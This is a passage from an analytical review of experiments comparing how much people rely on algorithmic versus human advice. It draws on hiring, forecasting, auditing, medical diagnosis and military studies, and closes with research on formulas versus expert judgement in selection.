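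When the advice was wrong, the students followed the algorithm more than Schmid, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion. When it was right, they followed Schmid slightly more. Overall, they followed the two about equally often but were a little better at telling when Schmid was wrong.

The table shows the odds ratios for adherence to the algorithm, relative to the human, in both experiments.

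| | Wrong advice | Right advice |
|---|---|---|
| French recruiters (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux) | 1.86 | about 0.76 |
| Students (Cecil and colleagues) | 1.35 | about 0.91 |
| HR employees (Cecil and colleagues) | 1.14 | about 1.15 |

All three groups followed wrong algorithmic advice more than wrong human advice, but the effect is much smaller where both sources presented their advice in the same format. The HR employees are the group most like the French recruiters, and their ratio is close to 1. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.6 for the HR employees and from about 1.2 to 3.0 for the French recruiters, so a single true ratio, such as 1.4, could fit both results. Still, the comparison suggests that the French figure is partly due to how each source presented its advice.

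Schmid, a new colleague, also had less authority than the French expert, who headed an agency with a record of working for the company. If people tend to defer to software, AI-Hire should easily have had more influence than she did, so the lack of a clear effect among HR employees is stronger evidence against that tendency.

The HR employees relied too much on advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an algorithm or a human. They decided correctly on 68 percent of résumés without advice, 71 percent with correct advice and 56 percent with wrong advice. Wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy about four times as much as correct advice raised it.

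Three further experiments by Cecil and colleagues, with 791 students in total, compared AI advice with and without an explanation. Some explanations highlighted the words in a résumé that mattered most to the software. Others showed a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant met it and red otherwise. The bars should have made some errors obvious, since an applicant could have all green bars and still be rated "unsuitable". Neither kind of explanation significantly reduced how often students followed wrong advice, even when they had unlimited time to read.

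This is some evidence against the idea that the French recruiters resisted the mistaken expert because the expert gave reasons they could check, though spoken reasons may work differently from coloured bars. The format could also matter simply because a matching rate may look precise and make it easy to rank two candidates.

### When recruiters see both recommendations

In a follow-up with 746 professionals, *Recruiters' Behaviors Faced with Dual (AI and human) Recommendations in Personnel Selection* (2023), Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux showed recruiters an algorithm's and an expert's recommendations side by side. Recruiters again saw two résumés, one more suitable than the other, and the two recommendations sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted. The slides, *Comment l'intelligence artificielle transforme les pratiques de recrutement ?*, give the percentages of recruiters who chose the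 suitable candidate.

| Recommendations | Chose the suitable candidate |
|---|---|
| None | 64.6% |
| Both right | 79.9% |
| Both wrong | 48.3% |
| Algorithm right, expert wrong | 59.7% |
| Algorithm wrong, expert right | 50.0% |

Participants again trusted the expert more in every condition, by 0.36 to 0.72 points. Even when the expert was wrong and the algorithm was right, average trust was 7.30 for the expert and 6.58 for the algorithm.

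Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux conclude that recruiters follow an algorithm that is wrong more than an expert who is right. The last row of the table does not support this, because exactly half of the participants sided with the algorithm and half with the expert. Their stronger evidence is that performance fell significantly below the control group's only when the algorithm was wrong and the expert was right. But a significant drop in one condition and a non-significant drop in another do not show that the conditions differ.

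It is fairer to compare the last two rows directly. They should be about the same if both sources had equal influence, but they differ by 9.7 points in the algorithm's favour. With groups of about 150 people, a gap that large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. Averaged over the two rows, participants sided with the algorithm in about 55 percent of conflicts and with the expert in 45 percent. The results of both French experiments favour the algorithm, so it may well have somewhat more influence on French recruiters, but neither experiment establishes a strong general preference for it.

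The follow-up is more convincing evidence that stated trust doesn't match behaviour, because the same people rated both sources. In the first experiment, different people rated each source, so the groups might have used the scale differently. Participants in the follow-up said they trusted the expert more but sided with the expert no more often. An employer who used a survey of recruiters' attitudes to predict how much they would use an algorithm would probably underestimate its influence.

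In an earlier choice experiment, recruiters favoured a human recommendation over an algorithm's score. Oberst, De Quintana and colleagues (2020), in *Recruiters prefer expert recommendations over digital hiring algorithm*, asked 135 recruitment professionals to make 20 choices about hiring a pharmacologist. The candidates differed in their score from a hiring algorithm, the strength of a co-worker's recommendation, and their gender. This method, choice-based conjoint analysis, infers how much each attribute matters from the trade-offs people make. The recruiters were willing to accept a lower algorithm score for the strongest possible recommendation from the co-worker. The candidate's gender made no difference.

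Such trade-offs depend on the range of each attribute. A recruiter may learn more from the difference between a lukewarm and an enthusiastic recommendation than from a difference of a few points in an algorithm's score. The recruiters may also have assumed that a co-worker knew things about a candidate that software could not. Either could lead recruiters to give the co-worker's recommendation more weight even if they didn't distrust algorithms. Swapping the labels on the two recommendations would test for distrust.

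The result also does not quite contradict the French one, because Oberst and colleagues asked what recruiters would give up for a colleague's strongest endorsement, while the French recruiters had résumés that could show either source to be wrong. Recruiters may prefer a colleague's endorsement when they have little other evidence, and still fail to reject an algorithm's mistake even when a résumé could reveal it.

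Preferences for human advice also extend to decisions about existing employees. *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (Kares, 2023) compared automated, human and combined support for hiring and for bonus payments in two experiments with 170 and 154 participants. Participants trusted combined support about as much as human support alone, but trusted fully automated decisions less. Some participants saw a shortlist made up mostly of men, and their judgments of this possible bias did not differ according to who or what had produced the list. The lower trust in automation is weak evidence of which advice people would follow, given how far trust and choices diverged in France.

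### Experiments without a human adviser

Many hiring experiments compare an algorithm's advice with no advice or with better advice from the same algorithm. Examples include the German experiment on biased scores for Turkish applicants and the field experiments with recruiters in *Better Together* (2025). Such experiments can show that people rely heavily on an algorithm, but not whether they would rely less on a person.

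Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found some of the heaviest reliance on AI recommendations. They asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five candidates to interview for jobs such as nurse practitioner or housekeeper. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to read the résumés and, in most rounds, a simulated AI's recommendations. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose more people from one group than the other.

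Participants favoured white candidates about half the time when they had no AI advice or when the advice treated white and non-white candidates equally. For high-status jobs, 90 percent of choices favoured white candidates when the AI recommended only them, and 91 percent favoured non-white candidates when it recommended only them. For low-status jobs, the figures were 85 and 86 percent. When the AI's recommendations were less biased, participants chose white candidates at roughly the rate the AI recommended them.

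The near-identical percentages are evidence against selective adherence, in which recommendations of white candidates for high-status jobs would have influenced participants more than recommendations of Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates. Participants' beliefs about race and status, and their scores on a test of unconscious associations, did not help predict their choices either. In an exploratory analysis, people who said the recommendations were unimportant to them barely changed their choices when a strong bias fitted the stereotypes, but their choices changed by about 49 percentage points when the bias contradicted the stereotypes. They may have recognised the bias more easily when it matched familiar stereotypes.

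These rates do not show that people would follow an algorithm over good evidence to the contrary, because the candidates were equally qualified and the recommendation only broke a tie. In France, recruiters had to go against the evidence to follow a wrong recommendation, and far fewer did. The rates with equally qualified candidates may also be a little high, because the researchers dropped every round in which a participant chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. This was a reasonable check on attention, but it removed some choices that went against the advice.

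A version of the experiment with a human recruiter's recommendations would be easy to run. If participants given a colleague's recommendations favoured the same group 90 percent of the time, the experiment would show that people accept any plausible tie-breaker, not that they defer especially to AI. The finding would still matter for discrimination, because a biased system can advise thousands of recruiters in the same direction, which a biased colleague usually cannot do.

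Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested two ways of making people check an algorithm's advice. Their 93 participants, 90 percent of them full-time students, had to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. The researchers planted three mistakes in each set of ratings. For instance, the dashboard underrated one applicant because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants had to click through to the applicants' details to find the mistakes.

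One group read a warning that similar systems make errors. Another read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. A control group read only basic instructions.

The warning made people check more. In the first task they opened about 15 detailed pages on average, compared with 8 in the control group. But their choices did not improve significantly. They picked an average of 4.39 of the five best applicants in each task, while the control group picked 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. The warned group also rated their own decisions more highly, so the warning may have made them more confident.

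The task was probably too easy to show whether the extra checking helped, because even the control group got more than four out of five right. Across all participants, those who looked at more details tended to choose better applicants, with correlations mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. But conscientious people may both check more and choose better, so these correlations do not establish that a warning would help in a harder task.

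Telling participants that they were responsible and would have to justify their choices had no significant effect on what they checked or whom they chose. This is mildly discouraging for the follow-up that Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed, which relies on a similar expectation to reduce selective adherence. The evidence is weak, however, because the groups had only about 30 people each and students in a laboratory may already expect someone to evaluate them. Also, no participants received ratings from a human, so a similar warning might have made them check a colleague's ratings just as carefully.

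## The same advice labelled as human or algorithmic in other decisions

In the experiment by Cecil and colleagues, HR employees followed advice from a recruiter and from a computer program about equally often when the format was the same. Researchers in other fields have long used this *label-swap* design, in which only the stated source of the advice changes, to study advice on subjects from share prices to chest X-rays.

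### The weight of advice

Many of these experiments ask for a number instead of a choice. Participants make an estimate, receive advice and make a final estimate. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the advice that a participant covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an official expects 200 applications for a city grant. An algorithm predicts 300, and the official raises the estimate to 240. The official has moved 40% of the way to the algorithm's prediction, which gives the advice a weight of 0.4 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). A colleague who also starts at 200 reads that a consultant predicted 300 and moves only to 225, a weight of 0.25. If these were averages over many officials, the source effect would be 0.15 in the algorithm's favour.

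People usually stay closer to their own estimate than to the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets on 17,296 people. It found that people moved 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. Describing an adviser as more competent can therefore increase the weight of the advice by 16 percentage points.

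People's general habit of discounting advice can also look like distrust of algorithms, since a doctor who overrides an algorithm might override a colleague just as readily. Kostopoulou (2026), in *Advice taking in medical decision making*, notes that clinicians often prefer their own judgement to a statistical algorithm, and uses research on advice-taking to explain this preference.

The measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the official had started at 298 and ended at 304 after a second look at the figures, the advice of 300 would get a weight of 3. Researchers often exclude such cases or cap the weight at 1, and either choice can affect the results.

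Source labels matter in the City Manager Game, an online forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026). The 69 participants, who played it as a university course assignment, forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They then saw advice labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and forecast again. The researchers had written all the advice beforehand.

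The average weight of advice was 0.44 for the human expert, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.38 for the city's AI. But when Liu and Sinchaisri fitted a single weight to all the revisions for each source, the city's AI had the highest weight, at 0.65, compared with 0.55 for each of the others.

The order changed because the fitted weight depends more on people who start far from the advice. Suppose one participant starts 100 away from the advice and moves 80, while another starts 10 away and moves 1. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.1, which average 0.45, but a single weight fitted to both revisions by least squares is about 0.79.

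Participants therefore seem to have followed the city's AI especially closely when its advice was far from their own forecast, which is the situation most like a low score beside a good written evaluation. This finding is probably not reliable, because the confidence intervals for the fitted weights largely overlap (0.42 to 0.79 for the city's AI and 0.37 to 0.71 for the expert). The difference could also come from the tasks or from practice, since each source advised on only two tasks and everyone saw advice from the city's AI first and from the human expert last, with feedback after every round.

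The game also measured whether people look at advice at all, which most label-swap experiments do not measure because they display the advice automatically. In ten rounds, participants could see the personal AI's forecast only if they typed a code in time. They obtained it in 51 percent of rounds with a four-character code and 25 percent with a ten-character code. Of the 69 participants, 20 never obtained it, though some of them tried and ran out of time. No human expert's advice required a code, so the game cannot show whether people would make more effort to see a human expert's advice.

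### When the algorithm gets more weight

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. They named this effect algorithm appreciation and observed it across several forecasting and estimation tasks. In one of the experiments, 88 percent of participants who could choose between the two sources chose the algorithm, according to *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024).

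The effect was weaker among professional forecasters, who relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites this result, along with a later review, as evidence that experts are often more averse to algorithms. Some of this aversion may just be confidence in their own judgement, which would make them discount a colleague's advice too. Either way, managers who have supervised staff for years may behave more like the professionals than the laypeople.

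*Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task* reports that participants changed their answer 31 percent of the time after advice from an algorithm and 18 percent of the time after advice from other people. The odds ratio is about 2.05, higher than the 1.86 for wrong advice in the French hiring experiment.

Preferring algorithmic advice can be sensible. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* cites a review of 136 studies in which algorithms were on average 10 percent more accurate than human judgement. The paper itself found that the preference grows as a task gets harder.

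In autumn 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, Sele and Chugunova asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had done on a mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as family background and favourite subject. They could get a prediction from a statistical model or from an earlier participant. Like Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, Sele and Chugunova told participants that both sources were equally accurate, in this case off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The two predictions for a pupil never differed by more than two percentiles.

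Participants who had to accept the prediction unchanged chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time, and those who could adjust it chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often. Participants who could adjust the prediction were equally likely to do so whether it came from the algorithm or the person. When they did, they changed it by similar amounts, about 10.5 percentiles for the algorithm's prediction and 11.4 for the person's.

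Sele and Chugunova call this automation bias. The gap in adjustment size is statistically significant (p < .01), but it is less than one percentile on a task where the typical error is about 18 percentiles. Including the predictions that participants left unchanged shrinks the gap to half a percentile and makes it only marginally significant. Participants thus clearly preferred to consult the algorithm, but they followed it only very slightly more closely.

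Participants also adjusted the worst predictions less often than the better ones (60 against 64 percent), whichever source they came from. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people fail as an "emergency brake". But a prediction could be badly wrong because a pupil had done unusually well or badly for someone with that profile. Participants saw the same profile as the algorithm, so they often had no evidence of the mistake. A manager with a colleague's written evaluation has additional evidence that could reveal one.

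The human adviser in these experiments was usually an ordinary person with no special knowledge, so the comparison favoured the algorithm. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to estimate how much of a partly AI-written news article a human had written. The students relied more on both ChatGPT and linguists than on other students. Their preference for ChatGPT over other students is weak evidence about whether a school board would prefer an algorithm to a team of consultants.

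Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward made the more relevant comparison, in criminal justice, in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (2022). People trusted algorithmic risk assessments more than those of human experts. They still trusted the algorithm highly after reading that it did no better than laypeople or was poorly suited to the task. That trust is hard to explain as a reasonable guess about accuracy. The finding is probably the best evidence from outside personnel decisions for expecting people to follow algorithms more than experts. However, trust did not predict the French recruiters' choices well.

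### When the human gets more weight

An older experiment found the reverse. In *The Relative Influence of Advice from Human Experts and Statistical Methods on Forecast Adjustments*, Önkal and colleagues (2009) asked people to forecast share prices and then showed them advice. Participants adjusted their forecasts more when they were told the advice came from a financial expert than when they were told the same figures came from a statistical method.

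This result partly reflects when the experiment was run. In 2009, a "statistical method" meant a formula, and few participants would have thought of anything like today's AI systems. But the experiment also compared the algorithm with an expert, while Logg's compared it with ordinary people, and that may explain more of the difference in results than the ten years between them.

Researchers disagree partly because they define algorithm aversion differently. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* collects these definitions and finds that some researchers use the term only when people reject an algorithm that is recognisably better, while others use it for any disapproval of algorithms. A person can be averse in the second sense and still follow an algorithm's advice as often as a human's.

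Aversion in the stricter sense seems to grow with the stakes. In a laboratory experiment, *When it really matters* (2026) found that people were less willing to use an algorithm when the decision was especially important, even though the algorithm was recognisably better than the human expert. Ending a teacher's contract is an important decision, so this might help explain why the Dutch civil servants followed the algorithm less than the experts. It would not explain why the citizens, who faced the same kind of choice, treated the two alike. The Zurich experiment also showed that choosing an adviser is different from weighing advice already received.

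In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska tested whether people hold mistakes against an algorithm more than against a person. Their 212 participants imagined buying airline tickets, a winter jacket and shares, then learning that they had chosen badly. Participants were more willing to consult an expert again than an algorithm, but following wrong advice did not lower their opinion of the algorithm more than of the expert. This suggests that people can prefer human advice without judging an algorithm's errors more harshly, which is the usual explanation for algorithm aversion. The evidence against that explanation is weak, however, because the scenarios were hypothetical and the purchases mostly small.

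### When the label makes little difference

Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, offer a way to reconcile some of these results. They gave online workers the same suggestions on several kinds of task, labelled as coming from an AI or from a group of people. Participants' beliefs about whether AI or people were better at a task affected whether they used the advice at all. Those who did use it gave it similar weight under either label.

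If that is right, the source matters mainly when people decide whether advice is worth considering. The Zurich students fit this fairly well, since they strongly preferred to consult the algorithm but treated its predictions nearly the same as human ones. A Dutch participant looking at a table of scores and written evaluations may already be past that point.

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib et al., 2024), participants who read advice encouraging dishonesty behaved about 15 percent more dishonestly than those who read no advice, while advice encouraging honesty had no significant effect. Telling participants whether an AI or a person had written the advice did not change their behaviour. Advice to cheat may mainly give people an excuse, whether it comes from an AI or a person.

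Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reran the analysis on the original data and confirmed these results, which also held under other statistical choices. Their work rules out calculation errors but cannot show whether new participants would behave the same way.

### When other evidence contradicts the advice

Most of the experiments so far gave participants little reason to doubt the advice. A few others showed participants evidence that conflicted with it, as the Dutch experiments did.

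The closest parallel to a low score that conflicts with a good evaluation comes from auditing. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford and colleagues had practising auditors review a client's estimate of a complex figure in its accounts, then gave them contradictory evidence from either their firm's AI system or a human specialist. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from the AI, particularly when the client's estimate used relatively objective inputs. Siding with the client's management against the AI is much like siding with a teacher's written evaluation against an algorithm's score, as the Dutch civil servants tended to do.

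Klingbeil and colleagues found the opposite in *Trust and Reliance on AI* (2024). In their experiment, a game with real payoffs, participants followed advice more when they knew that an AI had produced it, even if it contradicted the information in front of them and their own assessment. This is almost exactly the automation bias that worries the drafters of the AI Act.

A student thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), used a simplified online version of the same game. Participants received advice from ChatGPT in half the rounds and from another participant in the other half. They followed both kinds of advice about equally often, including under time pressure, which should have encouraged them to defer. The simplified game may have left out something important, but the result is a reason not to rely heavily on the original finding.

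Doctors seem to accept wrong advice whether it comes from an AI or a human. In *Do as AI Say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate under either label. The radiologists among them rated the advice lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI, but its mistakes still misled them.

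In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants saw clinical advice, labelled as human or algorithmic, that either fitted the evidence or conflicted with it. They were slower to accept the algorithm's advice than the human's but agreed with it just as often. According to the study's statistical model, they required more evidence before accepting or rejecting an algorithm's advice. This caution is the opposite of the mental laziness that researchers often blame for automation bias.

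### The West Point experiment

The most detailed recent comparison is a military study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). It tested 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The public sample came from an earlier, identical experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

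In each of ten rounds, participants saw a partly obscured aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had learned to check the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their choice or switch. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

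Cadets switched in 6.5 percent of rounds after advice from the AI and 6.1 percent after advice from the analyst. The public switched in 12.1 percent of rounds after the AI's advice and 11.1 percent after the analyst's. Neither difference is significant (the odds ratios are about 1.07 and 1.10). The switching rates are roughly twice as high in the same paper's summary statistics, at 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, so the exact levels are uncertain.

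How well tested the adviser was mattered much more to the cadets. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still being tested, an odds ratio of about 1.9. If the experimenters had described only the AI as well tested, they might have mistaken this effect for deference to machines.

Kahn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public. They looked at the easier rounds, where all three features were at least partly visible, and counted how often participants switched from their own answer to a wrong one from the AI. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimate that the public did this in about 18 percent of cases and the cadets in about 8 percent.

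That comparison involves only the AI's mistakes. Cadets switched about half as often as the public whether the AI or the human analyst advised them, so they would probably have followed fewer of the analyst's mistakes too. They may have been surer of their answers, with good reason, since they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds. The public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance, so for many of them the shape of a wing was hardly evidence against the advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

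The same problem affects what Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice from the AI. Participants in both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, and much more often than they followed wrong advice. People who have just committed to an answer tend to stick to it, so these participants might have ignored a correct human analyst just as often.

In the full sample of 9,000, the differences between the labels were statistically significant, although even very small effects can be significant in a sample that large. Horowitz and Kahn report that the effect depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The Dutch civil servants who knew about government algorithms followed the algorithm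 less than their colleagues did, which loosely fits the levelling off among the most knowledgeable.

### Do these experiments agree?

The table shows the results where other evidence could contradict the advice.

| Experiment | Evidence against the advice | Effect of the algorithm label |
|---|---|---|
| Commerford and colleagues | The client's own estimate | Less weight |
| Klingbeil and colleagues | Information in the game and participants' own assessment | More weight |
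| Gaube and colleagues | The X-ray | Similar loss of accuracy from wrong advice |
| *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* | Clinical evidence | Slower acceptance, same rate of agreement |
| Kahn and colleagues | The aircraft's features | Odds ratios of 1.07 and 1.10, not significant |

The studies found no consistent preference for human or algorithmic advice. Doctors, cadets and young members of the public treated the two about the same, as the Dutch citizens did, while auditors discounted the AI's advice and players of a game over-relied on it.

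The idea that professionals resist algorithms and laypeople defer to them fits only some of these results. It fits the auditors, the forecasters tested by Logg and colleagues, and the difference between Dutch civil servants and citizens. But the French recruiters were professionals, and they followed the algorithm's mistakes more than the expert's. The laypeople in the aircraft experiment and in the simplified version of the game showed no clear preference.

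An auditor who corrects a client's accounts may have to defend the correction to the client, and a human specialist can help with the argument in a way that software may not. A manager who dismisses somebody also has people to convince, unlike the cadets and the players of a game. For dismissal decisions, the auditor result therefore deserves more than equal weight among the five.

When people combine advice by a simple rule, conflict can also seem to influence them more than it does. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans how likely it was that the person in a photograph was over 21, showed them an AI's verdict, and asked again. Participants changed their estimates most when they had been nearly certain and the AI contradicted them.

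People who start further from the advice have further to move, so that result can sound like deference in the face of contrary evidence even if everyone gives the advice the same weight. Suppose everyone moves a tenth of the way to an AI verdict that they read as "20 percent likely". Someone who starts at 90 percent drops by seven points, and someone who starts at 50 percent drops by three. Kovach and colleagues found that a model of roughly this kind fitted their data well. They included no human adviser for comparison.

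### When the source matters, according to meta-analyses

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, propose that people prefer AI to humans only when they believe the AI is more capable and do not think the task calls for attention to a person's individual circumstances. The researchers tested this in a meta-analysis, which combined the results of 163 studies covering 93 kinds of decision. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud or sorting large sets of data, and humans for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

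The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports the size of the preferences in several versions of the analysis as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In one version, people preferred AI by 0.20 where both conditions held and preferred humans by 0.36 to 0.70 elsewhere.

Even where both conditions held, results varied widely. An estimated 80 percent of comparable studies would fall between −0.26 and 0.66, so a new experiment on such a task could easily find a preference for humans. Sorting tasks by how analytical or emotional they were did not work as an alternative to the two conditions, so it is too simple to expect people to trust algorithms more on analytical tasks and humans more on emotional ones.

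Judging a teacher seems to call for individual attention, so the framework predicts a preference for the human experts. The civil servants' choices fit that prediction, but the citizens' do not. However, the explanation in the MIT article is about the people being assessed, who see themselves as unique and want a recruiter or doctor who recognizes that. The teacher would presumably feel this way, but a manager choosing among three teachers has less reason to, and may even welcome a score that ignores individual circumstances because it makes the teachers easier to compare.

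Other meta-analyses also find a modest average preference for humans. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people, mostly about consumers' reactions to AI, and found an average d of −0.21. Results again varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find a d anywhere from about −1.2 to 0.8. Zehnle and colleagues describe resistance to AI as fast-changing and often an artefact of how researchers study it. Their data span two decades, so the average mixes reactions to simple formulas with reactions to ChatGPT.

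The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis in which people who only evaluated advice rated AI and human advice about equally, while those who had to decide whether to act on it generally preferred human advice. The preference was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance.

A manager deciding on a teacher's contract falls between these cases, because the manager has to act on the advice but the teacher bears most of the consequences. Participants in a survey experiment bear none. If personal relevance matters this much, the Dutch experiments may understate how strongly a manager would prefer a human expert when a mistake could mean losing a good colleague or facing a lawsuit.

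## How much numbers count against written and spoken impressions

In the Dutch experiments, about nine in ten participants kept the teacher with the lowest score, whichever source they were told the score came from. Most therefore seem to have trusted the written evaluations more than the score. Research on personnel selection has long found that people rely too much on their impressions of candidates. More recent experiments, however, have found that people favour information presented as a number.

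### Interviews against grades and test scores

In *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and predicted that student's grade average for one semester. The interviewers also saw the student's earlier grade average, which the experimenters described as the best statistical predictor. Most of them then predicted the semester average of a second student they had not met.

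Interviews made predictions of grades worse. The predictions correlated with actual grades at .31 after an interview and .61 without one, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Interviewers would have reached .65 by repeating the earlier grade average.

In 26 of the interviews, the interviewee gave nonsense answers during the second half, secretly following a rule based on the first letters of the last two words of each question. These interviewers thought they had learned as much as the others did, rating the usefulness of what they had heard at 3.31 out of 4, compared with 3.00 and 3.12 in the two groups that got honest answers. Dana and colleagues conclude that people can build a coherent story from almost anything a candidate says, and that irrelevant details then dilute the useful information.

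The accuracy figures come from only five interviewees and seven semesters, and the earlier averages all lay between 2.81 and 3.32, so a few surprising semesters could have changed the correlations a lot. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews with eight other students. Their predictions were about equally poor with an interview (.28) and without one (.26). The earlier average predicted these students' grades less well (.37), so an interview had less useful information to obscure.

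The interviewers in the first experiment also took the number into account, as their predictions still correlated with the earlier average at .53 to .67. Even when people use the number, an impression can do harm by pulling them some way from a good prediction.

Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid (2016), in *Overconfidence in personnel selection*, found similar harm among people responsible for hiring. As Scientific American's *Interviews May Lead Us Astray When Hiring Someone* describes the task, managers saw pairs of profiles based on real airline employees and tried to pick the better performer. All saw scores from tests of intelligence and conscientiousness, and some also saw interview scores. Those who saw interview scores chose worse and were more overconfident. When students bet points on similar choices, those with interview scores lost more of their bets.

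However, these managers never met the candidates or read a description of the interviews. They saw the interviewer's impression as a rating, so they were weighing numbers against other numbers. They gave too much weight to interviews, but this doesn't show that people prefer words to numbers.

People's beliefs about where a number came from can also matter when no algorithm is involved. Lievens, Highhouse and De Corte asked 163 experienced store supervisors to rate job applicants based on their scores for personality traits and mental ability. The weight supervisors gave extraversion and mental ability depended on whether they believed the scores came from a written test or an unstructured interview.

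Highhouse (2008) argues in *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection* that people resist tests and formulas because they believe somebody could in principle predict job performance almost perfectly. A method with a known error rate therefore looks defective to them. The abstract, which Decision Science News reprinted, also describes a "myth of expertise" that leads people to rely too much on intuition. A school board with these beliefs would distrust the consultants' score for the same reasons as the algorithm's, so the score's source would not affect how much weight the board gave it.

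### What judgement costs in accuracy

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies to estimate how much accuracy people lose when they weigh the evidence in their heads. Each study compared experts' overall judgements with a formula that used the same information or less. The table gives the average correlation of each with what the candidates later achieved.

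| Outcome | Experts' judgement | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Results in job training | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Grade average | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic results | .46 | .47 | .46 |

Kuncel and colleagues report that formulas improve the prediction of job performance by more than 50 percent, which is right for .44 against .28. The strictest estimate, which adjusts for a formula fitting the group it was developed on better than later groups, puts the improvement at about 43 percent and shows no advantage for predicting advancement. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) write more cautiously that combining information mechanically "matches or outperforms" judgement, which describes the whole table better.

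The figure for job performance comes from nine samples of uneven quality. At least six are unpublished, and in two of those the experts had judged fewer than half as many people as the formula had. Another compares the results of two earlier meta-analyses. But the formula did better than the experts in all nine, so its advantage is much more certain than the size of that advantage.

Kuncel and colleagues think the most likely cause of these losses is that experts weigh evidence inconsistently, giving the same kind more weight for one candidate than for another. In earlier research, a formula that used an expert's own average weights predicted better than the expert did. An expert who gave test scores the right weight on average could still lose accuracy by varying it from case to case, so the losses don't show that experts prefer impressions to numbers.

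Supporters of judgement reply that a person can notice an unusual fact that a formula leaves out. Psychologists call such facts "broken legs", a term from Paul Meehl, who started the debate over formulas and judgement in 1954. One example would be the suspicious erasures at the school that Sarah Wysocki's pupils came from. In the research that Kuncel and colleagues review, experts' judgements added little or nothing to a formula's predictions, so managers who often override a formula will probably do worse overall. They still have reason to consider good evidence that the formula's inputs are wrong.

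### The same statement as text and as a rating

Niessen, Kausel and Neumann (2022), in *Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction*, varied the form of the information people saw about a candidate, whereas the interview experiments also changed its content. They asked 68 first-year psychology students in the Netherlands to predict the grades of earlier applicants to their programme and whether each would drop out. Participants saw an applicant's school grades, an admission test score and a personal statement of about 250 words. The researchers accurately told them that the school grades and test score were good predictors and the statement was a poor one.

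Each participant judged ten applicants with the statement as text, ten with the participant's own rating of it from about a week earlier, and ten with somebody else's rating. Niessen and colleagues then estimated how much each piece of information contributed to the predictions. In predictions of dropping out, the statement had 17 percent of the total weight as text and 6 percent as a rating. In predictions of grades, it had 4 percent as text and 2 percent as a rating.

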